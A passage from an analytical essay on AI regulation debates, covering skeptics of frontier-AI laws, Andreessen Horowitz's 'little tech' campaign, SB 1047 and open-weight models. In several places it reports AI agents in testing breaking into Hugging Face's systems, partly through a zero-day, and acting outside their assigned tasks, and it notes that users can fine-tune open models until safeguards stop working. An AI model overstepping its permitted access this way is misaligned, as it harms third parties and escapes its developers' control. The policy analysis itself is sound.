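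This is a case for different laws, some of which Ng named. He praised the Senate for passing a bill against deepfake pornography and the Federal Trade Commission for acting on fake reviews. In his Senate statement, he supported mandatory transparency for companies whose products reach many people, with duties that grow with the number of users. At Sciences Po, LeCun likewise preferred to regulate AI in fields such as health and transport through existing law.

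The argument is partly right. Training computation is a crude measure of danger, and even a small model can give lethal medical advice. But governments do regulate some general-purpose components when failure would be bad enough. Aviation authorities, for example, certify engines separately from the aircraft. Laws that regulate how AI is used also do little against someone already planning a crime as serious as mass murder, and the developer may be the last law-abiding party able to intervene.

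The agent incidents exposed a further gap. Ng's statement describes a model as technology, not an application, while it sits in a company's data centre, "subject to testing and experimentation", before any end-user has access to it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face at that stage, so a law that regulated only applications would not have covered how OpenAI ran its tests. Ordinary law against computer intrusion might still apply, but only after the damage.

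### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they are expanding into a book, gave the skeptics a theory of how AI changes society. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They object that both utopian and dystopian forecasts treat AI as a separate species.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, innovation and diffusion, which run at different speeds. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan used programming as the example. Language models are the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is the innovation, and diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Progress in invention is weak evidence of diffusion, because evaluating a model does not show whether a product based on it is useful. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan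 and Kapoor expect adoption to trail technical ability by decades, since institutions and regulators slow it.

The essay's outline, which the blogger Jonathan Stephens reproduces, calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and examines accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Based on its theory, the essay recommends reducing uncertainty as a main goal of policy and resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risk. A resilient society can absorb and recover from failures, so it does not have to prevent every dangerous model from existing. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

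Figures on business use fit the theory fairly well. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%, even though models improved greatly over that year.

Critics have answered the essay at length. One reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that would not make its theory wrong. A better objection is that some dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted. Hospitals may take twenty years to trust a system that a criminal can use the day it comes out. Developers adopt their own models even sooner. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Amodei based his September 2026 call for a slower pace partly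 on early signs that AI systems were helping to build their successors, and partly on agents acting outside their assigned tasks. Both happen inside the laboratory, where the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on have little influence.

The essay's policy advice is more convincing than the reassurance it draws from its forecast of slow change. Safety tests and incident reports reduce uncertainty, so someone who accepts the whole essay could consistently support a law that requires them. It would be harder for that person to support a law that tried to prevent powerful models from spreading.

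### Li: rules on models would hurt university research

Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, predicted that SB 1047 would do the most damage to universities, the public sector and small companies, which were already behind the technology giants. Universities could suffer directly, by having to comply, or indirectly, by losing access to other people's models.

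She conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but worried that they would cross it if governments invested in university AI on the scale she wanted. That problem seems remote. A university able to spend $100 million training one model could presumably pay for a safety plan too, and the bill would have begun planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

The indirect harm is more plausible. Students and academics learn from models that companies publish for anyone to download, and they cannot produce equivalents themselves. Li feared that the bill's shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", would make programmers reluctant to build on such models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", which would exempt a copy running on a university's own machines from those requirements.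 Companies might still have published fewer models for fear of liability, and open-model developers also disagreed about whether this would happen.

Yoshua Bengio (2024) replied to Li in Fortune nine days later, arguing that the bill would protect both consumers and innovation. TIME reported that he also signed a letter stressing that the bill covered only the largest models and that their developers had already promised many of the same precautions.

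Li also objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. The ethics researchers would have recognised that complaint, but it is an argument for an additional law rather than against this one. She said she was not against governing AI and offered to help the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, write something better. After vetoing the bill, Governor Newsom proposed that she lead a group of researchers in devising new guardrails, according to Fortune (2024).

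Li's argument is about how developers and universities respond to law, so newer models and rogue agents have little bearing on it. Because SB 1047 was vetoed, its effects on developers and universities could not be observed. California's later law, SB 53, is a poor test of that argument because it has no shutdown requirement.

### Gary Marcus doubts the technology and wants it regulated

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that making them bigger will not produce general intelligence, a view close to LeCun's. His skepticism did not lead him to oppose regulation, and in *Dear Fei-Fei* he defended SB 1047 against Li point by point. He wrote that developers would have to take "reasonable safeguards" against specific disasters, including mass casualties, large cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits on its own, but would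 not have to foresee every use of a model. Companies had already volunteered to do much of this at meetings at the White House and in Seoul.

Marcus's two positions are consistent. An unreliable system can do harm without general intelligence if people connect it to important machinery or believe it when it is wrong. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind similarly signed the 2023 statement on extinction, yet said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. Whether to regulate depends on how much harm a system could do, what a rule would cost and whether existing law already covers the problem. The distance to human-level intelligence affects the potential harm but has little bearing on the other two.

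### Company ties

Three of the skeptics had money or a job at stake in the industry. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in November 2025. His startup, AMI Labs, has since raised $1.03 billion from investors including Bezos Expeditions, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Its business depends on there being something better than a language model. Ng's article in TIME disclosed that he runs AI Fund, an investment firm, and chairs LandingAI and Coursera. Li co-founded World Labs, which had raised $230 million by September 2024 from backers including Andreessen Horowitz. In *With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy*, Lovely complained that Fortune had not mentioned the company when it published Li's article.

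These financial ties do not show that the skeptics were wrong. Whether a $100 million threshold covers university models does not depend on who invests in World Labs. Nor does a tie show that someone holds a view because of the money. LeCun criticised language models while he worked at Meta, which was investing heavily in them, and he kept that view when his financial interest changed. Hindustan Times reports that he left after disagreeing with Mark Zuckerberg about the direction of research.

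Ties matter more when an audience has to take someone's word. Legislators cannot check judgments such as Ng's 1 in 1,000 or LeCun's three years, so it is reasonable to ask what each man stands to gain. Li's case is similar, because Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress cited her article when they opposed SB 1047, and Pelosi presented her as California's leading AI academic. They were relying on her standing as well as her reasoning, and, as Lovely points out, their statements did not mention her company either.

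The skeptics have questioned their opponents' motives too. Ng told the Senate that large companies exaggerate AI's dangers to keep out competitors and that nonprofits do it to raise funds. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Those motives may be real, and they are a good reason to check a laboratory's warnings independently, but Anthropic could profit from regulation and still be right about what its models can do.

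## Venture capital and the case for "little tech" (2023 and 2024)

Ng's suspicion that large companies exaggerate AI's dangers to keep out competitors was a side point in his Senate statement. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm usually known as a16z, made it the firm's main argument against regulation and then the basis of a political programme. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, developed the argument over thirteen months in two essays, a submission to the British Parliament and a declaration on behalf of startups.

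### From an essay to a political programme

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen went through five fears about AI and rejected four of them: that it would kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality. He called the first a "category error", arguing that software has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". But software can do harm without being alive, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did.

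Andreessen accepted the fifth fear, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. This is a large concession, because frontier-AI bills mostly address outcomes such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. He replied that these acts are already crimes, and that governments should use AI to defend against them. He then added a danger he considered greater than all the others, that China would dominate AI.

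Andreessen treated people who feared extinction and people who worried about bias or misinformation as two kinds of "doomer", although the two groups had been quarrelling in public since March. He objected to the second group on free-speech grounds, arguing that once a system for restricting AI's output exists, officials and activists will keep demanding that it cover more.

The essay ends with a plan, which the literary scholar Alan Jacobs reproduced with scathing notes. It says large AI companies should be free to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", so long as they don't get a government-protected cartel. Startups should have the same freedom and no government help, and open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. At this stage Andreessen objected only to state protection for large companies, not to the companies themselves, which he called "jewels of modern capitalism".

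Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 took the same themes to new extremes, according to Fortune (2023). It also added a moral charge. 404 Media reported that he called impeding AI "a form of murder", because AI would have saved people who die without it. If that is right, anyone who proposes a delay has to justify the deaths it causes. But the count would also have to include people whom a badly tested model might kill, and Andreessen left them out. He also listed "risk management", which is roughly what a safety plan contains, among the ideas he considered hostile.

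The firm made a milder version of this argument to the House of Lords inquiry into large language models. In June, Andreessen had warned of a cartel resting on "incorrect" claims of AI risk. The firm's evidence, as Mehlman and Perault quote it, used almost the same sentence but called the claims "speculative". This was easier for legislators to accept, because they could agree that a risk was speculative without deciding that it was false. a16z's *written evidence on Large Language Models* also appealed to British interests, warning that "overbearing regulations" could hand Western leadership in AI to China.

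One claim in the firm's evidence to Parliament was wrong. People who want safety rules often point out that AI models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can fully explain why they produce a given output. The firm said that recent advances had "resolved this issue". It had told President Biden the same in 2023, in a statement that Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack also signed. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of models, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* recounts the episode on the website If Anyone Builds It, whose writers include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice for the view that AI could kill everyone. The source is hardly neutral, but the most damaging admissions it reports came from the other side. Martin Casado, a partner at the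 firm who had repeated the claim at a Senate forum, conceded when pressed that it wasn't true, and Carmack said he hadn't proofread the statement. The error favoured the firm's case, since outside testing would matter less if developers could look inside a model and see what it would do.

In December 2023, Horowitz announced that the firm would donate to "techno-optimist" candidates. By the following July, it had given nearly $50 million to political action committees, according to Dave Karpf's *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). Most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee, which spent $10 million against Representative Katie Porter. A comparable committee for AI, Leading the Future, came later.

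*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) identified startups as the group these donations were meant to help. It called them "little tech", in contrast to the established technology giants, and described bad government policy as the greatest threat to startups. Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support politicians who backed startups and oppose those who didn't, whatever their party or their views on other issues. Eleven days later, in *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates on AI, cryptocurrency and taxes, and told listeners they would support Trump.

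AI takes up surprisingly little of the Agenda. It is one of six complaints about the government, behind cryptocurrency and alongside defence procurement and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. The founders also did not mention the risk of extinction or catastrophe, which Andreessen had written thousands of words disputing a year earlier. This omission made the programme easier to support, because someone who thought AI might be very dangerous could still want to protect startups from large companies.

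### The capture argument, link by link

All four texts make some version of the argument that large firms exaggerate the risk and legislators respond with rules. Complying costs about the same whatever a firm's size, the argument goes, so small firms can't afford it and established ones benefit. In the Agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz describe successful companies as pulling "the rope ladder up behind them". The conclusion follows only if each step in the argument is true.

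Andreessen proposed testing the claim about exaggeration by watching what AI companies do rather than what they say. In 2023 this test gave him some support. Altman signed the statement on extinction and suggested a new federal agency, and a company that already has a licence may well benefit when others struggle to get one. Mehlman and Perault report that even Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission who had long wanted an agency to regulate social media, warned against "golden ticket" licences for large AI developers.

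The same test went against Andreessen in 2024, when California considered SB 1047 and the companies that were supposed to profit from regulation did not ask for it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill as it moved through the Assembly. IBM opposed it, Google opposed it unless amended, and Meta had "concerns". OpenAI and Anthropic were either lobbying against the bill or belonged to trade groups that were, though members don't always agree with their trade group. The companies may have wanted a licensing system and disliked this particular bill. In that case the argument applies to licensing, but a16z was using it against a bill that large companies were trying to stop.

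Alarm about AI led to little law in the United States during these two years. Congress passed no frontier-AI statute, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Andreessen cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent. Congress passed it to rein in banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then grew much larger. But the law may not have caused their growth, since they might have grown as much or more without it.

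Legislators who believe that capture is likely can still support rules. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), which drew on a16z's evidence, called the risk of capture "real and growing" and recommended better safeguards inside government. The committee wanted officials to measure new policies' effects on competition, invite outside criticism and publish proposed technical standards for consultation.

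Some compliance costs are close to fixed. A lawyer takes about as long to read a statute for a startup as for a large company, and the startup may need to hire one, while the large company already has a legal department. Other costs grow with the business. A laboratory that releases ten models has more testing to do than one that releases a single model, and a product with more users will probably generate more incidents to report. Neither Andreessen's June essay nor the Agenda estimates what a safety rule would cost.

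### The same bill for a laboratory and a startup

Suppose, for illustration, that writing a safety plan, paying an auditor and filing reports costs every company $2 million a year. That is 0.04% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $5 billion a year, but 20% of the budget of a startup that spends $10 million, a share 500 times as large. If a rule imposed these requirements on both, Andreessen and Horowitz would be right that it hurts startups more.

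A threshold changes the result. Because of SB 1047's $100 million threshold, any company it covered had to be spending at least that much.

| Company | Yearly budget | $2 million as a share | Covered above $100 million in training costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | $5 billion | 0.04% | Yes |
| Smallest developer above the threshold | Just over $100 million | Just under 2% | Yes |
| Startup | $10 million | 20% | No |

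If a rule has a fixed cost *F* and applies only to companies that spend more than *T*, compliance takes no more than *F*/*T* of any covered company's spending. With these figures the limit is 2%. Compliance would have to cost $20 million a year to take a fifth of the smallest covered developer's budget. The larger barrier to entry is the $100 million a company needs to train such a model, which it would need with or without the rule.

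A high threshold therefore keeps fixed costs from ruining startups. It even gives them a slight advantage, because the giants pay those costs and the startups don't. Some young companies, such as Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, are rich enough to cross the threshold. A firm that can spend $100 million on a single model is "little" only compared with Google, but it is also the most likely to challenge Google, so a rule that slowed it down would help the incumbents a bit.

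A threshold that counts computing operations instead of dollars also gets cheaper to cross as the price of computing falls. If that price halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years, and the $2 million would be 8% of that. Legislators can update the threshold, but startups would have to trust them to do it.

The argument is strongest where a rule has no threshold, or where an official can decide who may enter the market. It also has some force when a law offers a benefit that only large firms can afford. Matt Perault, who had co-written the article on regulation optimists and skeptics, later spoke for a16z in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He raised this problem with SB 813, a California proposal that would have protected developers from liability if they met certain requirements.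 If meeting them cost too much, only the largest companies would get the protection. The podcast's host, who takes AI's risks seriously, hadn't studied the point in depth but thought it worth raising with other people.

The firm itself has since asked for rules that treat large and small companies differently. a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), on antitrust guidance for companies that collaborate, argued that legal uncertainty falls hardest on startups. It asked for clear safe harbours (conditions under which a company knows it is acting legally) that depend partly on market power. A compute threshold similarly exempts companies too small to cause the problem.

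### Costs that reach startups through the models they build on

Investors reply that a law can hurt most AI startups without applying to them, because these startups build products on other companies' frontier models rather than training their own.

The effect on prices is probably small. Say the large laboratory sells $4 billion of services a year and passes its entire $2 million compliance cost on to its customers. Its prices rise by 0.05%, and a startup that spends $1 million a year on access to the model pays an extra $500. Even if that cost were a hundred times higher, at $200 million, the startup would pay $50,000 more, or half a percent of its $10 million budget.

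Losing access to a model would hurt a startup far more. A developer that fears liability for how others use its model may delay the release, restrict what customers can use it for, or stop publishing the trained parameters. The startup might then have to rebuild its product on a weaker model or accept a competitor's terms. In its British evidence, a16z said that academics depend on developers in the same way, and Li later made the same point when she opposed SB 1047.

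This version of the argument depends on how developers would respond to liability and whether a law holds them responsible for copies they don't control, and no longer on fixed costs. Rules that only require a company to publish a safety plan and report incidents give it much less reason to withhold a model. The investors' reply is therefore a reasonable objection to some forms of liability, but not to safety rules in general.

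### What the investors stood to gain

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and expect most of them to fail. Profits from the few that succeed have to cover the losses on the rest. Those profits usually come when the firm sells its shares after a stock-market listing or when a larger company buys the startup. Investors therefore have good reason to dislike anything that makes an enormous success less likely, including a rule that applies only once a company has become large.

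The Agenda closely reflects this business. Andreessen and Horowitz said that a tax on unrealised gains would kill both startups and the venture capital industry. They also complained that regulators were blocking large companies from buying small ones. That complaint is odd in a campaign against incumbents, since a startup that sells itself to a large company stops competing with it, but the startup's investors can make money from the sale.

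Investors' stakes in large laboratories blur the contrast further. Transformer reported that a16z, which managed $42 billion, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI. A rule that protected OpenAI from competition would have raised the value of those stakes, so the investors were acting against their own interest in this one respect when they opposed such rules. But SB 1047 would also have given OpenAI new duties and legal risks, and opposing the bill helped OpenAI avoid both. Which effect mattered more depends on the investors' other holdings and on the size of their OpenAI stakes, which Transformer does not give.

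Jacobs complained that Andreessen never applied his suspicions to himself. Andreessen argued in the June essay that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, an investor who profits from AI's growth and argues that AI is safe is probably one too. Andreessen didn't hide his interest, and ended the essay by saying that his firm was "thrilled to back" AI engineers. But his standard is too crude to apply to either side, because it condemns people for being paid to work on a subject they care about.

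The firm fought SB 1047 even though the bill exempted small startups. Yandle's theory suggests that an investor in those startups would have lost interest in the bill. The firm may have opposed regulation on principle, feared for its startups' access to models, or wanted to protect its larger holdings, and any of these motives would have produced the same campaign.

### Y Combinator and the effective accelerationists

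Y Combinator invests much earlier than most venture capital firms, and in far more startups. Sam Altman ran it before he ran OpenAI, and by 2024 Garry Tan was its chief executive. Y Combinator's main contribution to the campaign against SB 1047 was a letter from startups, whose founders could say, as a large investment firm could not, that the bill would hurt them personally.

The letter claimed that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Transformer reported that Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called that "categorically false" and a scare tactic. Few of the founders could have expected to train a model costing more than $100 million, so they were mostly defending companies they hoped to build or models they hoped to use. The signatures show that opposition went beyond a few wealthy investors, but they are poor evidence of how the bill would have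 affected the signers.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) helped in a different way, by turning enthusiasm about AI into an identity, with its own jokes and slogans, for engineers who felt that the press was treating them as villains. Andreessen and Tan both put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles in 2023, which is stronger evidence of sympathy than borrowing an argument from the movement. Andreessen's manifesto also has a section on the "techno-capital machine", a favourite phrase of the movement, and its list of "patron saints" includes the pseudonym under which Guillaume Verdon founded e/acc.

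There is much less sign that the accelerationist movement organised anything. In Transformer's account of the campaign against SB 1047, a16z set up a website with a form letter for voters, Y Combinator collected the startups' signatures, and trade associations lobbied. No accelerationist group appears in that account. Individual followers may have sent the form letter or argued for it online, but the movement has no formal membership, so it can't register a position on a bill, and nobody can say how many of the letters came from its followers.

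The investors also dropped the movement's vocabulary when they addressed politicians. Horowitz promised money to "techno-optimist" candidates, and neither e/acc nor accelerationism appears in the Agenda. "Little tech" was easier for a member of Congress to repeat. It also avoided a disagreement about AI's future, since many accelerationists would welcome digital successors to humanity, while Andreessen had told his readers that AI was a machine that people would always own and control. They had no reason to argue about this when the subject was a bill about safety plans.

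## Advocates of open models (2023 to 2026)

Andreessen Horowitz warned that developers who feared liability might stop publishing their trained models. The people who publish and host open models made the same complaint on their own behalf. Some were researchers who needed to see inside AI systems, and others worked for companies that expected to earn more if models were free.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. People often call these models "open source", although the developer may keep the training data secret and attach conditions to the licence.

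### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A closed model runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can read users' requests, block an account, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. This is as useful to a criminal as it is to a hospital that doesn't want to send patient records to another company.

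The developer also can't recall a model after releasing it openly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer can stop distributing the files and ask hosting sites to do the same, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on. Meta, for example, tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but copies spread beyond them in March 2023.

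Users can remove safeguards too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, until it stops refusing. Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers can do something similar to a closed model if its developer lets them fine-tune it. But that developer knows who the customer is and can cut them off.

### How the same duty falls on open and closed developers

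A law can use identical words for both kinds of developer and still ask much more of one than of the other.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Same work | Same work |
| Test before release | Can count on safeguards that stay in place | Has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards |
| Report incidents | Can find many of them in its own records | Depends on users, journalists or the police |
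| Shut the model down | Turns off its servers | Can't reach copies that others have downloaded |
| Pay for harm by users | Can watch for misuse and block it | Pays for the acts of people it can't see |
| Answer for modified versions | Decides who may modify the model | Doesn't know who has modified it, or how |

In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance concentrated on the last three duties. IBM and Meta had launched the Alliance, an association of companies, universities and nonprofits, in December 2023. The version of the bill it opposed required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it. The Alliance asked how a developer could do that after other people had downloaded the weights. This was a fair question, and legislators later limited key duties to models under the developer's control. The Alliance also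 suspected that the bill was meant to freeze open AI development at its 2024 level. That is hard to believe, because no openly available model had yet reached the bill's computing threshold, as the Alliance itself said.

On liability, Meta told Scott Wiener in June 2024 that his bill would discourage open releases like Llama. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, replied in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* that liability was "alien to tech" but normal for almost every other product. The comparison is limited because courts usually hold a manufacturer less responsible when the buyer has substantially altered the product, and letting users make such changes is much of the point of an open-weight model.

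The most technical argument was about modified versions of models. The bill offered a partial exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, but a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Developers also had to decide whether a model qualified before training it. The Alliance said that few models, if any, would qualify. Its complaint about timing is strong, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Its complaint about fine-tuning is weaker, because a terrorist would fine-tune the model, and a test that ignored this would miss the case the law was written for. It is still hard to decide how much extra training an outsider can add before the result should no longer count as the developer's model.

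The duties may still be fair despite this. If a model is more dangerous because nobody can switch it off, a safety law ought to place a heavier burden on such models. Advocates of open models therefore also need to show that publishing the weights adds little danger, or that the benefits outweigh the danger.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to settle the first of those questions. The 25 authors, writing in a personal capacity, included people from Princeton, Stanford, Hugging Face, Meta, Mozilla's AI company and EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models. They asked what an open model adds to the harm that people could already do, which they called its marginal risk. For example, if a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but a web search gives the same information, the model has added little.

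The test has six steps. One of the paper's examples was the use of AI to find security flaws in software automatically, and the paper's answers date from February 2024.

| Step | Answer for finding software flaws |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to look for flaws they can exploit |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw while defenders have to fix them all |
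| Describe the existing defences | Defenders use the same tools to find flaws first, pay outsiders to report them, and protect systems in layers |
| Look for evidence of added risk | The authors knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, and a closed developer might not be able to tell attackers from defenders |
| Ask how easily society could defend itself | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems |
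| State the assumptions | Defenders keep their better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models don't change the balance dramatically |

They concluded that the added risk was low. But when they applied the same test to fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models had added considerable risk and that defences would be hard to build.

They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different type of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. This shows that the case against open models was unproven in early 2024. They didn't claim that the models were safe, and their findings don't show that.

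How much risk an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an earlier brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, which allows a comparison with either closed models or older technology. An open model that is better than any search engine at planning an attack could add a lot of risk compared with older technology, but almost none compared with closed models if those have weak safeguards and are just as helpful.

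### What happens to the answer as models improve

The low estimate for software flaws depends on the last line of the table, which looked less certain by 2026. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so partly through a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix yet existed. These models were closed, so the attack isn't direct evidence about open ones, but it was the kind of example that the authors had looked for and not found two years earlier. If an open model can do the same, attackers can use it without anyone monitoring them.

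The same incident supports the other side. Hugging Face said it had defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). So the prediction that defenders would use open models was right. But Hugging Face is an AI company with expert staff, and it is much less clear that a small hospital or a town's water company could have done the same.

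The developer of a closed model can retire it or tighten its safeguards if an assumption turns out to be wrong. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues, according to Axios, that open models, which allow no such remedy, become harder to control as they become more capable. Nvidia answered that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". That is true, but the marginal-risk test measures how much open release increases a risk, and it can increase risks that closed systems also pose.

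Repeating the test for every new model creates another problem, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack 10% easier than the previous model did. Each release might pass as a small addition, but after ten releases the attack would be about 2.6 times as easy. Measuring every model against the same baseline would avoid this.

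Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged other limits. The test doesn't weigh benefits against risks, can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, and leaves out scenarios in which AI takes over, which they called speculative. It therefore doesn't address the concern of people who support frontier-AI safety rules mainly because they fear losing control of AI.

### What NTIA recommended

The federal government adopted the idea within months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the work. After reading 332 public comments, NTIA published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on 30 July 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047.

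NTIA focused on the marginal risks of open weights, meaning the risks they add to those that already exist. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, including by restricting access to models.

NTIA (2024) announced its report as a call for monitoring without mandatory restrictions. New America's Open Technology Institute welcomed the report's attention to competition and research in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024). But NTIA's proposals for collecting evidence included compulsory audits and disclosures, where appropriate, for both open and closed models, so a developer could welcome the report's position on open weights and dislike its position on audits.

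One of NTIA's more practical ideas was to measure how long open models take to match the best closed ones. During that delay, a government can see what a closed model does and prepare before anyone can download an equivalent. This only helps if the delay is long enough, and by August 2026 Chinese open models were getting "uncomfortably close to the American frontier", according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). NTIA itself warned that evidence of a danger might arrive only after someone had released a model that posed it.

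The Trump administration then passed up one way of collecting such evidence. The Straits Times, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that the administration told developers in August 2026 that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

### Researchers, companies and the alliance between them

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, organised a Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness in 2023. More than 1,200 people signed the statement, which called openness and transparency essential to safety, security and accountability. Its supporters wanted outsiders to be able to check AI systems, but a model's weights alone don't make that possible. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants to know where a model's biases come from also needs the training data, which few developers of open models publish. EleutherAI releases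 more than most, including training data and copies of its models saved at different stages of training, so that others can study how a model learns.

Hugging Face belongs partly in this group and partly among the businesses. It earns money from the site where developers share models, but its researchers also worked with the software firm ServiceNow on BigCode, a project with over 1,200 members. One of the project's aims was more transparency about how language models for programming are made.

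Meta's reasons were more commercial. It makes most of its money from advertising, so it lost little income by giving Llama away. Nolan writes that this gave Meta influence over the tools that outside developers use, even as rivals earned more by selling access to their models. IBM sells software and consulting to businesses, many of which want to run AI on their own systems, and a good free model makes those services easier to sell.

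The AI Alliance brought the companies and the researchers together. Like Andrew Ng, it preferred that the law regulate high-risk uses instead of models. If California kept its bill, the Alliance wanted a workable exemption, duties limited to what developers control, and explicit exceptions for open models. The researchers had less to gain than the companies from regulating uses, because such a law would relieve Meta of duties as a developer but wouldn't give anyone access to Meta's training data.

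Some members also appealed to the national interest. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Databricks, predicted in 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese startups took the lead in open models anyway, though the bill might have hastened this.

### Meta closes its models, then reopens some

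In a 2024 blog post, Mark Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". But a year later, in a memo reported by Fortune (2025), he discussed the risks of superintelligence, including that it could become a force for replacing much of society, and said Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

By then Meta also had business reasons to reconsider. *Life After Llama* reports that the company's Llama 4 models were poorly received in 2025, and that it spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI as part of rebuilding its AI division. That effort produced Muse Spark, a closed model released in April 2026. Developers who had built products on Llama were worried, although Zuckerberg promised open models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

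They began to arrive on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg argued that powerful AI should not belong to a handful of companies, and called it "inherently problematic" to treat extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. He still wanted some government involvement. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) lists his requests, which included lighter restrictions on training data, continued controls on chip exports, and legal protection for distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs). He also proposed that developers share unfinished versions of their models with the government.

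Zuckerberg proposed, as a safeguard, that Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This would be a real check on management if the directors used it, but the public could not enforce it and Meta could abolish it.

On 15 October Meta released the weights of a version of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers. A shutdown order sent to Meta would not reach either of them. The company said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Users can try to undo that training, and Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report. It would have been better to publish the report first, because nobody can recall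 the model once it is released.

Meta kept its strongest models, called Muse Wonder, closed, according to Arab 48's Arabic article *Meta makes "Muse Spark" available for download and local use* (2026). It likewise licensed the small Glimmer model for almost any use but put commercial limits on the larger one.

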